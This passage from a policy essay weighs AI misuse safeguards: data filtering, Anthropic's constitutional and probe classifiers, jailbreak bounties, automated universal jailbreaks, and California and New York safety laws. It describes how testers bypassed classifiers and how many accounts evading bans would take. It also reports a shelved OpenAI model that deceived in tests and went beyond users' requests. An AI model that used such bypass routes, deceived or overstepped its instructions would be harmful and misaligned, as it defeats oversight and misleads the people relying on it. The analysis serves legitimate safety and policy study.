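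Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. Token filtering reduces this problem, although Rathi and Radford's models still lost a little biology knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker in front of them, then training the model to refuse questions about that material when the marker is absent. This preserves useful science, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so the method probably offers much less protection than filtering once anyone can download the model.

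Mistakes are also expensive to correct. One full training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of processor time, which would cost about $62,000 at $4 an hour, and leading models need thousands of times as much computing. If a company discovers that its filter missed a set of dangerous papers, it can retrain the model or try to make the finished model unlearn them, though fine-tuning could quickly reverse the unlearning. If it has already published the weights, neither option will affect the copies people have downloaded.

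Removing too much data is easier to fix than removing too little. According to Rathi and Radford, a developer could add dual-use knowledge back fairly efficiently with further training, and could then offer the fuller model only to trusted users. A cautious developer therefore has good reason to filter aggressively at first, though a commercial developer may filter lightly at first to avoid complaints from biologists.

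### Why a pass rate is a poor target

China's standard suggests passing a collection of training data if software finds at least 98 percent of a sample acceptable. In a collection of 10 billion documents, that pass rate would allow 200 million failing ones. Suppose that 25,000 of the 10 billion would be useful to a weapon-maker, roughly the number that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The score would be almost the same whether all or none of them were among the failing documents, because they make up only 0.00025 percent of the collection.

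A check by hand wouldn't help much. The standard's minimum sample of 4,000 items would contain an average of 0.01 of these documents, so about 99 inspections out of 100 would find none, even if the developer had not removed any.

A better measure is recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches. With a recall of 98 percent, a filter would miss 500 of the 25,000 dangerous documents. Those 500 might repeat what is in any textbook, or they might include the only clear account of a crucial step. A fact is also more likely to get through if it appears in many documents. If 50 documents contain the same fact and the filter has an independent 2 percent chance of missing each, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

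A model may need more than one document to learn the fact. But Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labeling errors made an accurate filter significantly less effective, and they warn that larger models might learn from the few examples that slip through. To calculate recall, a regulator would also need to know roughly how many dangerous documents the collection contained.

### Is filtering the exception to lock-in?

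Data filtering is the best counterexample to critics' assumption that a mandated technique will be fragile, at least for open-weight language models and for knowledge that is rare and hard to collect. Undoing it takes the missing material as well as computing power. Requiring filtering would probably displace little else, because it adds less than 1 percent to training costs, it works well alongside refusals, and developers who publish their weights have few other safeguards that last.

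The case for filtering is much weaker for cyber skills and protein models. A filtering mandate could also lock in an inferior method. In the 15 months after *Deep Ignorance*, researchers published token filtering, active suppression during pretraining and better ways to confine knowledge to removable parameters. If a law passed in August 2025 had required developers to keep dangerous documents out of the training data, it would have prohibited the methods of Shilov and colleagues and of Roland and colleagues, which deliberately train on those documents. When labels were unreliable, as they often will be across billions of documents, those methods removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did.

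## How robust input and output classifiers are, alone and in layers

A developer that finds a gap in its data filter may have to retrain the whole model to close it. A gap in a classifier is much easier to fix because the classifier is usually far smaller than the model it screens. The best classifiers now stop most known attacks with few drawbacks, though skilled testers with enough time have still bypassed them. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out, so these results apply only to models that a company runs on its own servers.

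### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of content to allow and content to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives examples from a constitution for chemical weapons. Allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. A classifier trained only on forbidden content could easily learn to block anything that mentions chemicals.

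A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category in the constitution. Software translates and rephrases these, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks. The developer adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifier on the whole collection. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule and repeat the process, without needing thousands of handwritten examples.

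Anthropic's first version used separate input and output classifiers. After each new token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a cutoff, the system stopped the answer. This design let users read an answer as the model wrote it, but someone could still receive the opening of a harmful answer.

The software around a classifier can fail too. In Anthropic's first tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak because of a programming error. The output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. An inspector who tested only the classifier would have missed the error.

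### The prototype and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering outside testers up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

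But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, too much for general use. A system that blocks that much traffic is bound to stop many attacks, so its success is weak evidence of what a usable classifier can do.

Anthropic then trained classifiers that needed less compute and had a much longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. When the model relied only on its own refusals, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4 percent.

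The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

That test was static, although it included some attacks unlike any in the classifiers' training data. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try adaptive attacks. It challenged people to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of those who tried, 339 succeeded on at least the first question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

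The system held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to learn whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found. But the attackers had only a week, and most people with the skills to build a weapon presumably did not take part.

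### The 2026 successor

Through further testing, Anthropic found that its two-classifier design could miss an exchange that was dangerous only when read as a whole, because the classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute.

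To reduce compute, the system splits the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed. As a model writes, it produces many thousands of these numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score, z. It then converts the score into a probability of harm:

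p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Using Google's Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If the training penalized the probe for every harmless-looking token in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to treat ordinary openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

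wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here wₜ is the weight on token t, and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. In an exchange of two tokens with scores of −2 and 3, the weights would be 0.7 percent and 99.3 percent, so the harmless-looking token would hardly matter. The team also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

When the probe's score passes a cutoff, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with 55 percent of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

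Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in bounty programs. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
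| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, which is very little evidence. If the final design were no better than the first, testers making 198,000 independent attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The apparent improvement over the two-stage design without a probe has about an even chance of being luck. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because experts outside the bounty program used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design.

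The reduction in extra computing is much better established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computing for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the earlier classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures differ partly because Opus 4 takes more computing to run, but the table shows a large saving even when both are measured the same way. Anthropic also reports 87 percent fewer refusals than with its original system, though the reduction is only about a third compared with the first design in the table, a later rebuild of that system.

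In January 2025, a company could have objected to legislators that a classifier mandate would add nearly a quarter to its computing bill. A year later, that objection barely applied, at least to companies able to copy the design.

### False alarms among 10 million chats

Suppose a service handles 10 million chats a day, ten of them harmful, and its classifier flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That is about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the classifier also catches nine of the ten harmful chats, only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent raises that to only about one in 560.

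Human reviewers can't easily check 10,000 flagged chats a day, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. Blocking the answers automatically avoids that work, and each wrongly blocked user loses one answer. But a company that banned accounts after a single flag would ban thousands of innocent people a day.

It can wait for repeated flags instead. If the 10 million chats came from a million accounts with ten chats each, and false alarms occurred at random, about 45 harmless accounts a day would get two or more flags. Across all the accounts, a harmless one would get three flags in a day only about once every eight days. Repeated flags would then be a fairly reliable sign of misuse.

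False alarms tend to cluster, though. A toxicologist, for example, may ask ten suspicious-looking questions in a row. If the 10,000 false alarms all fell on 50,000 chats about advanced biology, the service would block a fifth of those chats while its overall false alarm rate stayed at 0.1 percent. An average over all traffic can therefore hide a serious problem for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

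### How much a second and third layer add

Suppose a service has refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier, and each stops 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they all fail on the same attacks, 10 percent get through, the same share as with one layer.

Even a partial overlap in the layers' weaknesses removes most of the benefit. Suppose 5 percent of attacks beat all three layers because of a shared weakness, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer can stop 90 percent of attacks, but about 5 percent get through all three, 50 times as many as with fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

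OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest how much real checks overlap. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult cases of high-risk activity and reported the share the system caught from the request, from the answer and overall. The last row below shows what the overall figure would be if the two checks failed independently, assuming OpenAI counts a case as caught when either check catches it.

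| Share of high-risk cases caught | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| From the request | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall, if the checks failed independently | 98.7% | 94.9% |

In biology, the second check helps, but less than it would if the two checks made mistakes independently. In cyber, checking the request as well as the answer raises the catch rate by less than one percentage point over checking the answer alone. The two checks share a design and a set of rules, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

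Developers can reduce the overlap by making the layers work differently. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which attacks were dangerous than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on similar data. The probe and a small classifier together also stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, and used less compute.

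Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution by replaying a sample of the bounty participants' attacks. The attack success rate was about 16 percent for a model without refusal training and 14 percent with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2 percent, and an output classifier reduced it further to 0.5 percent. Refusal training made little difference here partly because participants often reworded dangerous questions until they seemed harmless.

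Refusals can contribute much more when a developer improves them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier independently caught 80 percent of the remaining attacks, the share getting through would fall from 8.5 percent to 1.7 percent. OpenAI had concentrated on classifiers and other outside safeguards for GPT-5.6, then invested more in refusals for Astra. A law that told developers which layer to spend money on would have needed revision within months.

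All these percentages are measured across a set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak that beats every layer. The layers mainly make such a jailbreak slow and difficult to find, so the time experts need to find one is a useful supplement to the attack success rate.

### Expert hours and automated attacks

UK AISI reported that the time specialists needed to develop biology jailbreaks rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But the specialists' jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

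Progress has been slower in other subjects partly because a company may build a classifier for biology alone, leaving the model's own refusals to handle other kinds of misuse. AISI also points out that a capable model can become easier to attack if its classifier is weaker than the model and can't interpret inputs that the model can.

The time experts need to break cyber safeguards has not increased in the same way. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 a few months later, it again found universal jailbreaks, often within hours.

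As the GPT-5.6 testers worked, OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, its monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which a criminal would see. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more than a few hours. Still, the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

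OpenAI tested its safeguards against the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. The jailbreak succeeded on 83 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off, and on 10 percent with the safeguards on. After further repairs it succeeded on none, though that result applies only to an attack OpenAI had studied in detail.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced what it reports was the first fully automated attack known to have defeated Anthropic's classifiers. On harmful biology questions, answers scored 0 percent for technical detail without the attack and averaged 68 percent with the attack and some extra prompting. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the average was 75.6 percent. The attack cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

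Developing the attack, however, took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details and, before publishing, warned both companies, which developed specific countermeasures.

The attack also needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and AISI ran its OpenAI tests on accounts exempt from bans. If a company banned each account after 100 blocked requests, and the system blocked half of the attacker's queries, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Better screening of individual chats may not be enough, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many chats.

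Later evidence supports that advice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the same attack got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time on three newer Claude models, with less than a 5 percent loss of capability. Many earlier jailbreaks made models noticeably worse at science. In one of Anthropic's tests, two jailbreaks cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. Developers can't rely on that loss of capability for protection. But the newer study judged each exchange separately, so it doesn't show whether account monitoring would have caught the attacker first.

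### Whether "routinely defeated" is still fair

The phrase "fragile defenses" fits the twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* very well, including the classifiers among them. It also fits cyber safeguards as of mid-2026, since AISI defeated GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. It is now misleading for the best-defended systems' safeguards against biological misuse, because known attacks mostly fail and thousands of hours of work by paid testers produced few universal jailbreaks. Experts can still get past these safeguards, but they usually need many hours of skilled work or an automated tool that took months to build.

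Critics could reply that one expert is enough, because other people can use a jailbreak once somebody has found it. This objection is strongest when the company doesn't know about the jailbreak. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours, and an attacker needs the model's help throughout a 26-week laboratory project. If the company discovers and repairs each jailbreak within a week, the attacker has to find 26 of them, which takes 780 hours, but if the company never notices the first one, the attacker needs only 30 hours. Being able to retrain a classifier in days therefore helps little if the company takes six months to detect the jailbreak.

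Partial failures are much less dangerous. In the bounty program for the prototype, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used that 60 percent success rate in a simple model of a project with many steps. If a project had 20 steps and success at each were independent, the attacker would get all 20 answers only about once in 27,000 attempts. The calculation understates the risk from an expert, who may need help with only one step, but it explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

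### What naming refusals or classifiers would have changed

A 2024 law that required only refusal training would not have prohibited classifiers, and it probably would not have delayed them at Anthropic. The company developed its classifiers under a voluntary policy that allows it to deploy models with dangerous capabilities only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That policy is essentially a self-imposed outcome duty, and refusals that stopped 14 percent of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's test were unlikely to satisfy it.

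Sharma and colleagues had also tried improving refusals by training the model on successful attacks. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, which is one reason they turned to classifiers.

A company without such a policy would have had less reason to keep going. The prototype blocked nearly half of all traffic, and the next version was expensive. A company that had already satisfied the law with refusals could have stopped there and later told a court that it had done what the legislature asked. This is plausible because AISI found that protection depends mostly on how much effort companies put in. Yet some companies left their systems open to basic jailbreaks even without such a law, so it is hard to say how much worse a refusal mandate would have made things.

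A law requiring classifiers would lock in less than critics fear if it left their design open. A developer can change the constitution (the written rules the classifier is trained on), the training examples or the cutoff for flagging content and still be using a classifier. Retraining can plausibly take days, because software writes most of the examples and the classifier is small. Finding and confirming weaknesses takes longer. For example, OpenAI's private testers began work on GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before the launch in July.

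If a more specific law had required "an input classifier and an output classifier" in early 2025, it would have mandated the design that Anthropic replaced with an exchange classifier a year later. Lawyers could also have argued about whether a probe counts as a classifier, since it depends on the main model's activations. China's requirement to screen users' inputs, which allows methods other than classifiers, avoids most of these problems because an exchange classifier also reads the request before the model answers.

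Developers can weaken a classifier as quickly as they can improve it. If scientists complain about false refusals, a company can raise the blocking threshold in an afternoon and still have the classifier the law requires. A system that a regulator tested in March could be much weaker by April.

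## The argument that outcome duties leave developers unaccountable

A developer can loosen a classifier in an afternoon, so someone outside the company needs to notice and have the power to object. Opponents of outcome duties argue that no one would under such duties. They say the required level of safety is so vague that a developer can hardly fall short of it, and that the developer judges its own compliance. Outsiders discover a failure only after people are hurt. The penalty then comes too late to help the victims, and it is often too small to have deterred the company.

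Outcome duties leave developers answerable to no one only if all four claims are true. Legislators could make any of the claims false by writing the duty differently, and much of the 2024 debate over a California bill was about how to write it.

### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 mostly combined a process duty with an outcome duty for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could have sued for large penalties over an inadequate protocol before anyone was harmed. The bill required a few specific capabilities, such as full shutdown, but let developers choose their safeguards against misuse.

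In a July 2024 letter to a California legislative committee chair, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless the state replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would still have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. Officials could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

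Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write the rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and although senior staff had spent months drafting it, applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic said officials with no experience building such models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It also made the lock-in argument, even though the bill named no safeguard against misuse. It warned that being too prescriptive about testing risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

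Critics of the letter replied that the power to sue early was the bill's main way to prevent a catastrophe, and that a court can't undo an epidemic. Judges would also have to decide whether a protocol had been good enough, and they have even less experience building models than a specialist agency would.

The critics' other objection was that no company could pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a 2 percent chance of contributing to an epidemic that does $500 billion of damage, and a $300 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $200 million, and a developer that cared only about its liability would not buy it.

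In his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well where companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and badly where they couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers know their models best, but the damages from a large enough attack would bankrupt most of them, and victims might never learn which model the attacker had used.

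Legislators accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. In August 2024 they dropped the planned new agency and mostly limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied only to the largest models, whether or not companies were deploying them in high-risk settings.

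A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed that bill before it passed, praising it for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. That phrase is hard to defend as a description of SB 1047. In 2024 Anthropic had mainly opposed letting officials overrule a company's judgment about safety, which is quite different from requiring a specific technique. Officials need that power to enforce an outcome duty before harm occurs.

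### How vague the promises are

Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so how much the law requires depends on what the developer promised in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

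The scores on safeguards against misuse show where the frameworks are vague. A score of 10 percent means that a framework barely acknowledges the point, and 75 percent means that the framework covers it in substantial detail.

| What the framework should contain | Best score of the 12 |
|---|---|
| A description in words of how well safeguards must work | 75% |
| A measurable threshold for how well they must work | 10% |
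| Proof that the planned safeguards would meet the threshold | 25% |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |

No company had a measurable threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Anthropic's framework, one of the more specific, required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. A company and a regulator could argue at length about what each of those words means.

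Some promises also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to let outside testers attack its safeguards. Several companies measure their risk against what competitors' models already make possible, or reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. This gives them a reason to lower their standards when a competitor does.

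Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. They also scored documents rather than behavior, so a company with strong private safeguards and a short framework would score badly, while one that published strong promises and ignored them would score well. The study is good evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to these frameworks, but weak evidence about how safe the models are.

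SB 53 may make the vagueness worse, because if the state can fine a company for breaking its promises, making precise promises increases the risk of a fine. A developer that commits to a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent will be in breach at 2 percent. A careful lawyer would recommend committing to "appropriate safeguards" instead, since the developer would almost never clearly be in breach. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

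Defenders of outcome duties can reply that many legal standards are vague at first. "Reasonable care" means little until courts apply it, but after a century of cases a surgeon or a builder has a fair idea of what it requires. But catastrophic misuse is too rare to produce many cases, so AI developers would wait a long time for similar guidance. Legislators or a regulator could set a numerical threshold themselves if tests were reliable enough to support it. Current frameworks are vague partly because they let companies define the standard, which an outcome duty doesn't have to do.

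### Developers as judges of their own safeguards

A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 is the best evidence on self-judgment, because it concerns biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on platforms used by outside contractors. Anthropic pays these contractors, through vendors, to test its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker from getting hired.

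A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. It later had one of its models search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had a harmful purpose.

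In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. The company now says it had not considered the contractor platforms, and it has raised its rating for that period to low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

In February, Anthropic misjudged its own safeguards because it had overlooked a place where they were missing. Nothing suggests that it lied, but an outsider who read only the February report could not have corrected the error. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic chose to publish it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected the company to reveal them all.

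Companies can also change the safety thresholds they set for themselves. According to The Next Web, one of Anthropic's thresholds for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a developer that changes a threshold while its models are close to it will struggle to reassure anyone. Under an outcome duty set by law, the developer could not make that change alone.

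The most thorough outside check on a developer's judgment concerns a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research so much that companies can't keep the results safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave an estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but omitted how close it was to two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that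 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been passed. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. An outside reviewer with access to private data had questioned the company's judgment within three months, without a disaster prompting it to do so.

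OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against this argument, because the company judged its own product unfit for release, at considerable cost. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but found high levels of deception in its tests. The model also went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them.

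This case also concerns alignment (whether a model does what people intend), so it is limited evidence about misuse. An assistant that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is a worse product, and releasing one would have lost OpenAI customers. Weak safeguards against biological misuse don't drive customers away in the same way, so a company that is strict with itself about alignment could still be lenient about misuse.

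### Outside evaluators

Legislators could have auditors, rather than developers themselves, judge whether developers meet an outcome duty, as they have with company accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

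Auditing the whole company matters for catching lapses like Anthropic's. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot would have found the biology classifiers working normally, because they were missing only from another way of accessing the same models.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their systems. They want audits to state their assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. And they worry about auditors who depend on fees from the companies they assess, since a company could shop around for a lenient one.

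Access has improved quickly, though on the companies' terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The METR team that studied research acceleration saw far more, but METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore couldn't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

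Both companies have since let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are much better than the frameworks of 2025, none of which ruled out interference with outside findings. But they are voluntary, so the company that most needs outside evaluation may not invite any.

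### Acting before anyone is hurt

A duty can limit risk instead of requiring that no harm occur, so a regulator can act before a disaster. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over cooling towers that could have spread Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill, or even that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

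The first version of SB 1047 would have worked in much the same way, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk before harm occurs. The claim that outcome duties apply only after a catastrophe is therefore true of liability for harm and of most of what Anthropic proposed in 2024, but not of outcome duties in general.

State laws in the United States take a different approach. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier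 AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as a first for any state.

A developer can break any of these laws before anyone is hurt, for example by failing to publish a framework. But the laws impose process duties, and none sets a required level of safety. New York came closest to setting one with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that provision.

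Incident reports give less early warning than one might expect. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that death, injury or other harm has already happened, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers would probably not qualify, as long as nobody used the gap to hurt people. Anthropic also could not have reported the lapse before discovering it.

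The Illinois audits could catch such a lapse earlier, depending on what auditors have to check. If they check only whether a company followed its framework, the audit can be no more demanding than the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework already committed the company to roughly annual outside reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that the company had assessed its safeguards without checking whether they worked.

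### Fines, investigations and lawsuits

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than an hour. Under the EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover, the same company could face a fine of $300 million.

A fine deters a shortcut only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what the shortcut saves. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost more than $1.4 million at ordinary rental prices. A developer that promised such a search in its framework and then skipped it would save at least $400,000, even if it were caught and paid one maximum fine. That fine alone wouldn't make the search worthwhile, though a prosecutor might count several violations and the publicity could hurt more than the money.

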